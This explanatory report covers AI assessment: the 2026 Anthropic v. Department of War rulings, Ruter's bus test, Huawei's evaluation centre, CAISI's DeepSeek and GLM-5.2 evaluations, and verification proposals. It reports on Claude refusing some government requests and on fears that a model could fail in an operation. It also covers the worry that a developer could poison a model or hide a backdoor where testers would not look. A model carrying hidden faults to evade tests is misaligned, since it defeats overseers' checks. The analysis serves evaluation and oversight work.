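In 2026, two American courts applied similarly worded rules to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and reached opposite results on largely the same facts. Anthropic's customer was the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. Unless otherwise noted, the facts below come from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

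The department used versions of Claude made for national security customers, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions above.

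Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits concerned both capability and values. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. The department held that the armed forces, not a private supplier, decide how to use a lawful tool. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

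On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use a different law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes.

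The department feared that Claude would do too little, whereas accusers in dual-use disputes usually fear that a system will do too much. The relevant capability was what Anthropic, as the supplier, could do to a model that soldiers might come to depend on. Congress had defined "supply chain risk" in both statutes, with small differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (enacted in 2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (from a 2018 act) |
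|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect on the system or product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
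| Who heard Anthropic's challenge | The federal trial court in Northern California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

### What Anthropic could do to Claude

The department set out its case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. The memorandum conflates several claims about Anthropic's power over Claude, and the evidence for them varies widely.

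Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. China's regulator had made much the same charge against Nvidia's chips. Two Anthropic officers responded in declarations that once the company hands a model over to the department or a contractor, it can no longer access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The model doesn't change by itself. To give the department a Claude that behaved differently, Anthropic would have to train a new model and the department would have to approve it.

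The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael still declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off, before or even during an operation. He left this out of his next declaration a week later, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The California court treated the point as conceded. The government also abandoned the claim in the Washington case, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any, though nobody proved that there was no backdoor.

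The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" the next model before delivery and that the Pentagon might not notice. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware. Lin was unconvinced. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate the planned uses, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The government presented no evidence that this testing was inadequate, and it decides when to install a new model.

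The government's worry is reasonable on technical grounds. Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, and a developer who wanted to hide a fault would try to make it appear in situations that testers wouldn't think of. Lin found only that the government had not shown that the tests would fail, not that they would catch every such fault. But the government's argument applies to every developer of large models, and the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Like the short flights of the RS-26, this risk is not a reason to treat one member of the class as a threat. The department's explanation was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, which is a claim about intent.

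The remaining charge, which nobody disputes, is that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges note that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution" of principles and values. They add that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to get a suitable model running, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the outcome.

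The two courts describe the link between these refusals and the contract differently. Lin found the usage policy for military work "purely contractual", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The majority in Washington wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be right if Lin means models that Anthropic has already delivered and the majority means models it has yet to train. Even so, a model that refuses to help with nerve agents may still help with a lawful air strike. A test could measure how often Claude Gov refuses the department's lawful tasks, and the result would be better evidence of the danger to an operation than the fact that Anthropic trains in refusals.

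### The California ruling

Section 3252 required the department to identify a risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert its systems. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on restrictive terms, and that this met the legal definition. Judge Lin replied that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and hacks, and that a company stating its contract terms in public is doing the opposite. She cited the Senate's report on the bill, which was about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's own 2012 instructions, which referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

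The government also argued, less directly, that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, because the company had criticised the department in the press and one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin called this an inferential leap. The government could point to nothing Anthropic had done or planned to do to interfere with the department's work, and she refused to hold that a supplier becomes a potential adversary by asking questions and being stubborn about terms.

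Lin doubted that the government believed it either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. This evidence is suggestive but perhaps less damning than Lin thought, because a government can badly need a product and also distrust its maker, and supply chains are most worrying when both are true. The timing is harder to explain, because Hegseth announced the result on a Friday and the memorandum justifying it was dated the following Monday. The department had also skipped required steps. The record contained no actual discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office, although the regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

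Lin also ruled on constitutional grounds, which do not depend on the meaning of "adversary". She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand. These findings also covered the President's order to all agencies. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The department remained free to buy AI elsewhere.

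### The Washington ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Section 4713 covers "any person", so the department did not need an adversary. The argument was therefore about whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude.

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad motive because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority disagreed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's later petition, which says the judges took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", all of which a person can do with good motives. As the National Law Review, a legal news site, explains the decision, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design and operation in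 the plain sense of the word, and the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of why.

Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account on a conservative news site. But on his reading good intentions were no defence. He called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, since Anthropic openly trains Claude this way. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. It attributed the different result to the different wording, because in its view "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

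The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, but they are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing speech, while the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Both drew on the same history. The majority reasoned that speech could not be the cause because Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without any retaliation. Lin ruled out the restrictions because they had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Since the refusal became final in the same weeks that the quarrel became public, timing alone can't show which explanation is right. The government's own words support Lin's view, including the claim in Michael's memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The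 majority's view is supported by the fact that the department demanded the term before there was much publicity and kept negotiating after the publicity grew.

The judges also differed on procedure. The majority held that Anthropic's chance to respond after the designation was enough, given the need to act quickly. It accepted that the Secretary could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

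An assessor would need quite different evidence under these two statutes. On Lin's reading of § 3252, the evidence must concern people and their intentions. No number of test prompts would show that Anthropic is an adversary, although finding a function it had hidden in the model would strongly suggest it. On the majority's reading of § 4713, an assessor could quickly establish much of the case by giving Claude a task that Anthropic has trained it to refuse, or equally well by citing Anthropic's published documents.

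### The department's worry and the dissent

The best reason for a rule that ignores motive is that a commander whose software fails has the same problem whether or not its developer meant well. This concern was central to the majority's thinking. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May he had stressed that the model might be unpredictable, and that Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Thayer (2026) made a similar complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of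 a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

Two incidents gave some support to the worry. Michael declared that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If he reported this correctly, it was a poor arrangement for a war, in which an officer may have only seconds to decide and no way to call. The other incident was the executive's question about a military operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The D.C. Circuit describes a dispute over whether the contract allowed this use of Claude, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin describes a comment to a software supplier, after which Anthropic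 took no step to stop the use and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

All of this is a good reason for the department to buy a different model, and Lin agreed that it could. Whether it justified a formal finding of supply-chain risk is a separate question. The government said it needed the designation because Claude might otherwise return inside other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned this, and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors.

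Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. As the National Law Review summarises her opinion, she relied on an old principle of interpretation that a catch-all phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor honest. According to MeriTalk, she said she could not agree that Congress had this in mind.

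Each side has some support in the text. The majority's reading makes "sabotage" almost redundant, because anyone who sabotages a product also manipulates it. But it is hard to explain under Henderson's reading why Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate" in the later statute. Still, her warning about the breadth of the majority's definition is well founded. The National Law Review points out that the definition could cover a company able to cut off a customer for not paying or to send out a software update, and a large part of the software industry fits that description.

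Rules based on capability tend to cover nearly every supplier, because capabilities are common, so someone still has to choose which suppliers to exclude. Under § 4713, the head of the agency makes that choice and must also determine that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Courts could narrow the rule a good deal by applying those conditions strictly, but in this case the majority largely deferred to the Secretary.

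### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also repeated its claims about retaliation and the lack of any process before the designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November. It said the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then.

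If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the refusals that Anthropic openly trains into Claude would no longer count against the company, and the department would need evidence of deception or subversion, which it did not produce in California. For now the § 4713 designation stands, and Lin's permanent injunction does not lift it. A later article in the National Law Review advises defence contractors to treat the designation as binding.

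## Who can assess a system, and what access they need

An assessor's access to a system determines which of the four questions they can answer. In the dispute over Claude Gov, the Pentagon could test each new model before installing it, but most assessors have less access. An outside researcher may have only the same chat window as any customer, and a government worried about a rival's drone may have only photographs of it.

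### Five kinds of access

An assessor of an AI model might get access to the public interface, the interface with its safeguards switched off, the weights, the training records or the deployed installation. The weights are the numbers set during training, so a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model.

| Access to | Now | After modification | Made for | Will use for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A lower bound for the product | Very little | What the advertising says | Nothing |
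| Interface with safeguards off | A better lower bound, for the model itself | What removing those safeguards exposes | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Weights | The same, under the assessor's control | Direct tests of further training and new tools | Hints | Nothing |
| Training records | Whether the model has seen the test before | Clues about buried skills | The best evidence | Clues, if the developer is also the user |
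| Deployed installation | What this copy can do with its tools and connections | How fast its owner could change it | Some clues from how the owner equipped it | Past use, from logs |

When an assessor tests a product through its public interface, a success sets a lower bound on what the product can do, but a refusal shows little about its capabilities. The developer can also read the test questions as they arrive and replace the model without telling anyone.

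Some developers switch off the filters for an assessor they trust, or give them access to a version they never trained to refuse, so refusals no longer hide what the model can do. The model still runs on the developer's computers, however, and the assessor has to take the developer's word that customers get the same model.

An assessor who has the weights can run the model in private, attach other tools to it and train it further. Only access to the weights allows a proper test of what the model could do after modification. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run that test, including people who might misuse the model.

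Training records are mainly evidence of what the developer made the model for. If a company paid specialists to label thousands of pictures of armoured vehicles, its invoices will show this even if its brochure describes a different use. But the developer usually decides which records to hand over, so a gap in them proves little.

The deployed installation is the system as its owner runs it, with its connections, permissions and logs. A model connected to a power company's control room can do things that the same weights running on a laptop cannot.

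Having one of these five kinds of access does not necessarily give an assessor the others. For example, someone with the weights may never learn where the owner runs them, and an inspector in the server room may never see a training record. An assessor who negotiates for "full access" without specifying what it covers can easily get the wrong kind.

### Ruter's buses

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county, could examine the system as deployed because the buses were in its own fleet. In autumn 2025 it took two of them into a mine, which blocked external signals (Fortune, 2025). One was a new electric bus from Yutong, a Chinese company that is the world's largest bus maker, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

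Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes two scenarios, surveillance and outside interference. The cameras had no internet connection and could not send pictures out. Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. It could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop a bus or put it out of action. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

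Ruter's finding, which newspapers soon described as a Chinese "kill switch", contains two claims. The first is that Yutong can send software to this bus over a mobile network, and Ruter found the channel for doing so. The second is that Yutong can stop the bus, which Ruter inferred from what the channel connects to. Ruter does not report stopping a bus that way. Somebody would first have to write the command or update to do it, so the second claim belongs under "after modification", although the modification is a small one for the company that writes the bus's software.

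Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* (2025), an article in the German transport trade press, reports Yutong's statement that the accelerator, steering and brakes respond only to the driver, and that its update system is certified under UN rules and installs nothing until the customer consents. The claim about the controls doesn't contradict Ruter, since a bus without power can't be driven. Asking for consent is a procedure, and a manufacturer that wanted to disable a bus would presumably not follow it.

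Nahverkehrspraxis also called the comparison unfair because Ruter could have used a modern European bus with online functions. Nahverkehrspraxis is right that these two buses can't show whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, but the finding about the Yutong doesn't need a comparison.

Ruter's account does not discuss what Yutong or the Chinese government wants. The trade site electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) does address intent, and interprets the loose integration of the bus's systems as a sign that nobody was hiding a backdoor. That inference is reasonable, but an update channel that everyone knows about would work just as well as a hidden backdoor for stopping buses.

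Norway's transport ministry considered the claims separately in an August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026). It says the weakness can affect modern buses of any kind and origin. To judge intent, it uses the security services' threat assessments. It considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch direct cyberattacks on their own country's vehicle brands, but does not rule out an attack on the Norwegian fleet by someone. The ministry is also concerned about dependence. Norway's roads administration estimates that, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses will come from states outside its security partnerships by 2033.

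Ruter could protect itself without settling any of this. The Yutong has only one route to the outside world, so Ruter could start building a firewall across it and delaying incoming updates to inspect them first. These measures protect against a hostile manufacturer, a careless one, or a criminal who has broken into the manufacturer's servers.

### Huawei's source code

British officials faced a larger version of the same problem with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in Britain's telephone and broadband networks. From November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the products Huawei sold to British operators. It had about 40 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

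The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) covers the centre's work in 2019, when it completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of equipment as operators had deployed it. Its engineers could read Huawei's human-readable source code, but operators install the machine-readable files built from it, so a dishonest supplier could show the centre one program and ship another. The engineers therefore checked that the code they had read matched the products in the networks, which they called binary equivalence. They had managed this for eight product builds. Huawei made the job harder by supplying so many versions. Four operators between them used five versions of its 5G base station.

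The centre found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in publicly accessible parts of the software. While fixing critical flaws in its broadband equipment, Huawei introduced another major one. An attacker with the right knowledge and access might have read users' traffic or disabled part of a network.

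That finding concerns quality and what somebody could do with the resulting defects. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that led the work, wrote that it "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference". It said that a range of actors could exploit the defects, and that to its knowledge nobody had done so in Britain.

The sentence is about where these flaws came from. Chinese agencies might still have known about them, and the centre might have missed a better-hidden one. But carelessness is a good explanation for the flaws, particularly since the same company left duplicate components in its products and ignored its own coding rules, neither of which would help a spy much.

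The Oversight Board is also careful about counts of flaws, which mean little unless the assessor says how hard they looked. The centre reported far more vulnerabilities in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the rise to better searching and a few badly written components, and did not take it as a sign that Huawei's products had got worse.

Huawei owned the centre that evaluated its products, and the government that suspected the company vetted the centre's staff, which on paper badly compromised the centre's independence. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the safeguards. The NCSC was supposed to have sole discretion over which products the centre examined. The centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time, so that none of them could withhold the findings.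 Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere through budgets, hiring or the supply of equipment. For 2020 they found that six of nine hardware requests had arrived late, and that the letter giving the centre's director authority to run it had lapsed in December.

Even minor lapses such as late deliveries and missing signatures matter, because an owner who wanted to weaken an assessor would probably start with them. The board gave more weight to a contractual matter that had, in practice, limited the agency's freedom to choose products.

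In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products. New US sanctions affected how Huawei could make its equipment, and the agency doubted that it and the centre could still provide sufficient assurance about some of the resulting equipment. It did not cite a new defect or a Chinese plot as a reason.

### A competitor's government as assessor

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test the best-known Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights, but few people in China would call it neutral. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its tasks also include assessing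 the state of international competition and looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

That 2025 announcement opens with test results and then quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The first remark exaggerates the test results, and the second is a policy position that no benchmark score could establish.

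In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it trailed the frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, using nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI keeps the questions for one of its own benchmarks private, and a foundation does the same for another, so DeepSeek could not have trained on either.

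To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and takes the probability of success to be

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*),

where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability matches difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. The figure of eight months comes from asking when American models had stood where DeepSeek V4 stood, and the nearest match was GPT-5.

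DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Both results can be accurate because the lag depends on the subject. DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in three mathematics competitions, but it solved only 32% of CAISI's hacking exercises, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the exercises. Someone assessing the model as a possible cyberweapon needs the hacking score and can ignore the mathematics, but the eight-month figure weights the two fields equally.

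Critics doubt that American models are pulling away. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article from the German AI news site The Decoder, suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that the gap between the two countries has stayed fairly steady on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The Decoder took the widening gap from CAISI's chart, but in the text of its report, CAISI says only that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. A steady lag in months can also appear as a widening gap in points if everyone's progress speeds up, so part of the dispute may be about the units.

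CAISI's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its work, and some of that work is sound. It says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test to check that it had set the model up properly. It also reported a result that runs against its interest: DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its choice of benchmarks is weaker, because even an honest assessor can prefer tests on which its own side does well, and outsiders cannot rerun a private test.

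Publishing the settings and scoring formula, as CAISI largely did, lets a critic recompute the result with different weightings. Because DeepSeek V4's model weights are public, DeepSeek or a Chinese institute could repeat the public part of the evaluation and report where its numbers differ. The private tests are harder to repeat, since publishing them would spoil them. A joint test would help. Each side would contribute half the questions, and both would agree on the settings in advance and publish the result whatever it is. If the results on the two halves differed widely, that would show how much the choice of questions had mattered.

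### The 2026 rules

The main new American rule gives outside assessors no guaranteed role. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above a threshold and so count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that part of it authorises a licensing requirement.

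The order therefore has an intelligence agency answer the first of the four questions, what a model can do. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, no part in the process. Outsiders will not know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

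The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that the same official sets the standard and applies it, leaving nobody to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

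That would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the Department of War, which sponsors several of these centres and includes the NSA. This may not matter for most developers, but Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court against that department, so its assessor would work for the party making the accusation. The American order does not guarantee a domestic company a seat on an oversight board or an annual public report, both of which the British arrangement gave Huawei, a foreign company under suspicion.

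Rules for connected vehicles went further towards outside checking in 2026. The UK has brought into its vehicle approval law two UN regulations that require manufacturers to manage cyber risks and software updates. In May the transport secretary told a parliamentary committee that the country's vehicle approval authority had assessed the update arrangements for England's roughly 600 Yutong buses. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), mechanics install the updates in a workshop rather than remotely. This is reassuring about current practice, but finding out whether the buses could accept a remote update would require a test like Ruter's.

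Norway's proposals rely instead on where a bus was made. The Ministry of Transport wants to advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security. It admits that it does not yet know enough to judge technical fixes, and has asked the roads administration to develop that expertise. Until then, the ministry has to use the country of manufacture in place of a test, even though it writes in its own analysis that the weakness is not specific to any country.

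### Weapons that change with an update

Ruter's result for the VDL bus will hold for as long as nobody fits new equipment, because the bus cannot receive updates over the air. The Yutong can, so Ruter's result for that bus describes only the software on the day of the test. Autonomous weapons are mostly like the Yutong in this respect. An inspector might confirm that a drone will not attack until an operator approves the target, but the next day its owner could install software without that step, and the drone would look exactly the same.

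The neutron test that distinguished an SS-20 from an SS-25 did not have this weakness, because nobody can change a missile's warheads with a software update. Fujimoto and Benz observe that arms-control verification has depended on physical measurements like this, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Research into the inner workings of neural networks might one day offer a substitute, but they judge that it does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. They also note that AI can advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

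Remote connections already reach the core functions of civilian vehicles, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. One example is the Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars from outside. If a manufacturer can change how a car drives with an overnight update, an army can presumably change how a drone picks its targets in the same way.

Physical inspection can still establish some limits. A drone without a camera will not learn to recognise people from pictures, and one without a radio cannot take orders in flight. The explosive charge, battery and onboard computer also restrict what any software could achieve. But most drones that worry people already carry the camera, the computer and the explosive, so the inspector can certify only what the drone could do if modified, for example that it could attack without approval after a software change that takes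 an hour. Putin's complaint about the launchers in Romania was also about possible modification.

Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on later visits. This would reveal a change still in place at the next visit, but it would not prevent one, and an owner who expected a visit could put the old version back. Checking each new version properly takes a great deal of work. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, with a supplier that had agreed to cooperate. Such a team could not keep up with an army that updated its drones every week, and the army would be reluctant to show a rival its targeting code.

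### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Several researchers have worked out how rival states might check each other's AI without revealing secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run, and proving that a test result belongs to the right model.

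Counting chips needs the least new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. This could begin at once if governments allowed it. Confirming what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions, which needs little traffic, but not for a large training run across thousands of chips. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

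Both methods verify computing power. The third goal is to verify capability itself, and to solve the problem that the Huawei centre solved with binary equivalence. The model and the test would run inside a sealed part of a chip, which executes only code that both sides have approved and can show that the model being tested is the one in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this as running agreed code on inputs that each side keeps private. Both sides would see the score without the developer seeing the questions or the assessor seeing the weights. CAISI could in principle use this method to run its private benchmarks on a Chinese company's unpublished model.

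The hardware is the weak point. Recent chips already include a basic version of the necessary hardware, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it is probably not secure against everything a state could try. Data centres that the parties build and guard together might make up for this. Experts disagree about more ambitious devices that would verify what a chip has been computing. Some estimate that these would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others think they will never work. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, and that physical access can often be used instead.

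None of this equipment can detect what someone plans to do with a system. The lists also include whistleblower programmes, and Scher and Thiergart add interviews. These can help answer the third and fourth questions because employees may know what a system is for and what their superiors mean to do with it. But employees can be mistaken, and fear or loyalty may keep them from speaking openly. The sealed chip guarantees only that both sides get the true score of the right model. How well that score measures the model's capability depends on the test, and Scher and Thiergart judged the science of such tests to be still at an early stage.

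## Measuring what an AI model can do

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a language model that it placed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in capability. Three weeks later CAISI, the US government centre that had tested DeepSeek V4 in April, published its own measurements in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The report is a useful example of how a capability test works because CAISI recorded most of its testing choices, some of which changed the scores.

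Testers call bringing out a model's full capability "elicitation". It covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and any further training that the assessor gives the model. Poor elicitation produces low scores that look just like an incapable model's, and most of the precautions below help testers tell the two cases apart.

### Turning the claim into tasks

The claim that GLM-5.2 is a cyberweapon is too vague to test. Like the claims about the launchers in Romania, it has to specify a task, the conditions and a degree of success.

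CAISI used two hacking tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 markers the model reaches, ranging from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a deliberately weakened program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A good score on ExploitBench is evidence that a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, but it doesn't show that the model could find a new flaw, get into a hospital's network and stay there unnoticed.

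The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to test for a feared harm. The method that takes the fewest resources is to compare the model with an older one that people already consider safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, it probably adds little danger. An assessor who needs stronger evidence can ask experts what stops people from causing the harm today, then test whether the model removes that obstacle. The method that takes the most resources is to rehearse much of the attack from start to finish, with and without the model.

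The right test tasks also depend on who would use the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and a person's skills, money and equipment to a ladder, to which AI may add rungs. A state with its own nuclear industry may lack only a few rungs that a model could supply, while a novice with the same model would still have no centrifuges.

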